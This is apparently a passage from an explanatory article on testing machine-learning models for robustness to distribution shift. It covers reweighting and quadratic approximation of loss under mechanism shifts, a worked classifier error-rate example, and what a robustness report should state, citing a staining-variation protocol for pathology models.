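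Reweighting the data gives an estimate of the loss under any one shift, but the estimate can be noisy, and searching through all possible shifts is hard. For small shifts, Thams and colleagues replace the loss with a quadratic approximation, which makes the search manageable.

The earlier classifier shows how accurate the quadratic approximation can be. Its error rate was 60% when U = 1 and 10% when U = 0, and U equalled 1 in 10% of cases. If U were recorded in the evaluation data, the evaluator could calculate the effect of tripling the odds of U = 1. The share of cases with U = 1 would rise to 25%, increasing the overall error rate from 15% to 22.5%. The approximation gives 22.1%.

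Unlike a Wasserstein ball, this set contains only shifts that the chosen mechanisms could produce, and the result shows which variable is responsible. Thams and colleagues tested a model that classified gender from images and found that the model was sensitive to shifts in attributes that do not cause gender. But the method can change only the mechanisms of recorded variables. For an unrecorded confounder, the evaluator must still use a stand-in or assume a bound such as Γ.

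### What should a robustness report state?

Along with the score, a robustness report should state which mechanism changed, in what direction and by how much. In the worked example, ERM has the same risk on tests B and C, but its slope needs opposite changes on the two tests. Readers can work out which remedy to try from a statement such as "The average of U rose by three standard deviations, and its effects on X and Y stayed the same."

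In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology models*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) come close to this standard for one mechanism, variation in staining. They select reference staining conditions and simulate changes in staining towards measured targets, so a fall in performance corresponds to a known change in colour.

When a test uses a stand-in for the suspected confounder, the report should also state how closely the stand-in tracks it. For a test at an outside hospital, the report should describe differences in referral, equipment and labelling, and give the score of a model trained on that hospital's own data. If those differences are unknown, the result applies to that hospital but provides little evidence about others. For a calculated bound, the report should give results for several values of Γ, including 1, and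 state any assumption about the direction of the confounding.
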